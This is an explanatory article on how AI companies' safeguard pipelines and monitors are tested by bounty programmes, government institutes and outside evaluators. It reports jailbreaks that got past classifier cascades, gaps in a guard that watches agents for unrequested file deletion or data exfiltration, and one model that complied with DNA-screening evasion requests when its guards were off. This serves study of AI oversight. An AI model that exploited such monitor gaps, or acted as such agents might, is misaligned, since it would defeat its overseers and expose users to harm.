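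- It also replaced four of the eight questions, paid more for approaches that worked on every question and paid less for those that worked on only some. An approach that answered six of the eight still counted as a serious failure, but testers had less reason to submit one.

These changes push in different directions, so there is no simple way to correct for them.

The time testers needed to find failures is no more conclusive. The newest version's one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and the researchers point out that no other version had a longer minimum time. But a version with more failures is more likely to have one that testers find quickly. If the times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the quickest of five would take about six hours on average. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours, slightly longer than the newest version's 30.

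Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found an approach that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Expert testers outside the programme did, though it took substantial effort and automated tools. Such testers could also succeed against the newest version, even though nobody in the programme did.

During development and testing, Anthropic found bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers that could let harmful requests through even when the classifiers worked. Tests of the classifiers alone would not have revealed these bugs.

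### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first tier, a fast classifier, checks whether a conversation is about biology rather than whether it is harmful. If the conversation is about biology, a reasoning model decides whether the content falls into a forbidden category and blocks it if so. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a weapons request, so clever wording is less likely to make the first tier miss one. The drawback is that the reasoning model, which takes more compute, also has to check harmless biology conversations such as students' homework.

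In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that can browse and use software, OpenAI gives separate results for each tier. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

| Tier | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Material resembling live traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

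The pipeline's recall on harmful content could be above or below 80%, the product of the two stages' recalls. The topic classifier's recall was measured on all biology content, most of which is harmless, and the classifier might do better or worse on the dangerous part. The monitor's recall was measured on deliberately hard cases, including some that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary ones.

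OpenAI used yet other data to test the model's own training, without any guards. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by expert testers and 96.9% of a set resembling risky live requests. The 12.1% of difficult prompts that got unsafe responses can't be multiplied by the 20% that the two tiers might miss to get an overall miss rate of 2.4%, for the same reason and also because the requests that get past the model's training may be the hardest for the monitor to catch.

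OpenAI has since extended this approach to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first general-purpose model with protections designed for high cyber capability. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a single pair of tiers for both subjects. The first tier now combines text classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them triggers escalation. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

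OpenAI has also changed how it reports results. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports the two tiers' combined performance instead of separate recall and precision for each. It says only that the reasoning monitor on its own performed about as well as GPT-5.5's. The combined result is more useful for knowing what gets through, since it avoids the multiplication above. But without the separate figures, outsiders can't tell which tier causes the misses, or whether one has become worse while the other has improved.

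OpenAI also says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated. That is a sensible aim, but to check whether it worked, OpenAI would have to count how often the model and the classifiers fail on the same requests.

### Guards that watch the agent

Another guard on GPT-6 Astra looks for signs that the model itself is doing something the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. The guard reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and can pause or end a conversation.

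This guard's coverage depends on how customers connect to the model. OpenAI does not run it in one of its older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the guard can raise an alert but cannot join the requests into a single history or pause them automatically. It also runs alongside the agent instead of checking each action before it happens, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the guard intervenes. An average miss rate would not show these limits, because each applies only to particular customers or actions.

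OpenAI monitors its own staff's agents in more stages. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The company checks this system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are especially valuable because they can reveal misses that a fixed set of old incidents would not contain.

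### Google's probes

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, but the deployed probes may differ from those in their paper. Their reported error rates come from offline tests on stored prompts. Some of the harmless prompts were real user requests with personal details removed, so the false-alarm rates partly reflect live use. The miss rates come from prepared collections of harmful prompts.

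They also report that their probe methods did not greatly reduce the success of adversaries who adapt to the guard, and they doubt that any current method would.

### What outside testers could see

Outside testers have examined several of these pipelines with very different levels of access. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave prototypes to two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

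| Tester and system | Access | Were guards and model tested separately? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, ChatGPT agent | Prototypes, the monitors' reasoning and the text of the safety policy | Tested both, with no separate results published | Seven attacks that worked across many requests, all later patched |
| CAISI, ChatGPT agent | Prototypes | Tested both, with no separate results published | No separate findings in OpenAI's card |
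| FAR.AI, ChatGPT agent | 40 hours of testing over two weeks | No, but it recorded which layers failed | Three partial weaknesses |
| Four private firms, GPT-6 Astra | A test interface that showed which stage had blocked a request | No, but testers could see each stage's decision | No weakness serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions with guards on, guards off and no biological safeguards at all | Yes, the model was tested with and without the guards | Its own summary and full technical report |

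UK AISI found its seven attacks over four rounds, and OpenAI patched the system between rounds. The first rounds used an older model and an earlier set of guards, but the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Testers could read the monitors' reasoning, which made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an ordinary user. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests that the two institutes used, so the exercise tested how well the guards blocked those requests under attack, not whether they covered every harm.

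FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three weaknesses, each of which got past some layers but not all. It also warned that the pipeline relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could be a single point of failure, which is the common-cause problem in a live system.

The four private firms that tested GPT-6 Astra found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, used automated searches and found new ways to get help with developing cyberattacks, which the company then addressed. Access may not explain the whole difference, since the two groups may have used different methods and standards, but finding nothing is weaker evidence when testers have less access.

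The GPT-6 Astra card's section on outside safeguard testing mentions SecureBio and the four firms but no government institute, though government testers may still have examined the model. In its paper, Anthropic thanks UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions of its classifiers but does not attribute any results to them.

Governments have also tried to influence how companies do their own testing. In its 2025 guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards, UK AISI asks developers to state what their safeguards need to achieve, collect evidence that they achieve it, and plan to reassess them after release. A developer following the guidance would have to decide what counts as failure before seeing the results.

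### What switching off the guards revealed

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has published the clearest example of why the model and its guards need separate tests. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes requests for help evading the safety checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
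|---|---|
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| First version with the biological guards switched off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with the biological guards switched off | 100% |
| Versions with all production safeguards | 100% |

With guards off, earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. A test of the complete pipeline would not have revealed this, because the guards blocked every request. If the guards had failed, or if OpenAI had switched them off for a trusted customer, almost nothing would have stopped the model from helping.

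SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported the problem on 30 October and had an updated version to test on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). SecureBio needed less than three weeks to find the problem and confirm the repair on this benchmark. The problem was a sharp drop on a test that SecureBio had already run on earlier models, and a smaller drop or a new kind of harm would have been harder to spot.

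SecureBio tested the model without its guards, but did not test the guards separately by having them judge stored answers. Its results therefore do not show how many harmful answers the guards would miss if the model always complied.

An outside test of a complete pipeline can also show the cost of stronger protection. On SecureBio's benchmark of biology questions, OpenAI reports these results with safeguards on:

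| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

The miss rate fell from 33.8% to 17.1% with the newer system, but the false-alarm rate rose from about 1% to 4.7%. Some or all of the drop in misses could have come from a stricter threshold instead of a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The benchmark also counts an answer with no real substance as a refusal, so the figures include more than the guards' blocks.

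### Who checks the checkers?

A tester can be outside the company and still not be fully independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, as resident inspectors do in nuclear plants, and says they should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman objects that many members share funders and staff with one another and have close ties to the AI industry.

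Evaluators with similar training, funding and methods may overlook the same problems, just as similar guards do, so agreement among several of them may be weaker evidence than it seems. The links between these evaluators do not show that any particular result is wrong. Publishing the methods lets people outside the group look for mistakes. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and it reviewed its own work against the forum's standard for transparent assessments.

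In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, although many questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. These commitments alone do not settle whether evaluators will test guards separately from models or how much they will publish. To evaluate the guards, an auditor would need to be able to switch each one off and see every guard's verdict on the same harmful items. An auditor who saw only the pipeline's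 final decisions could not have found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.
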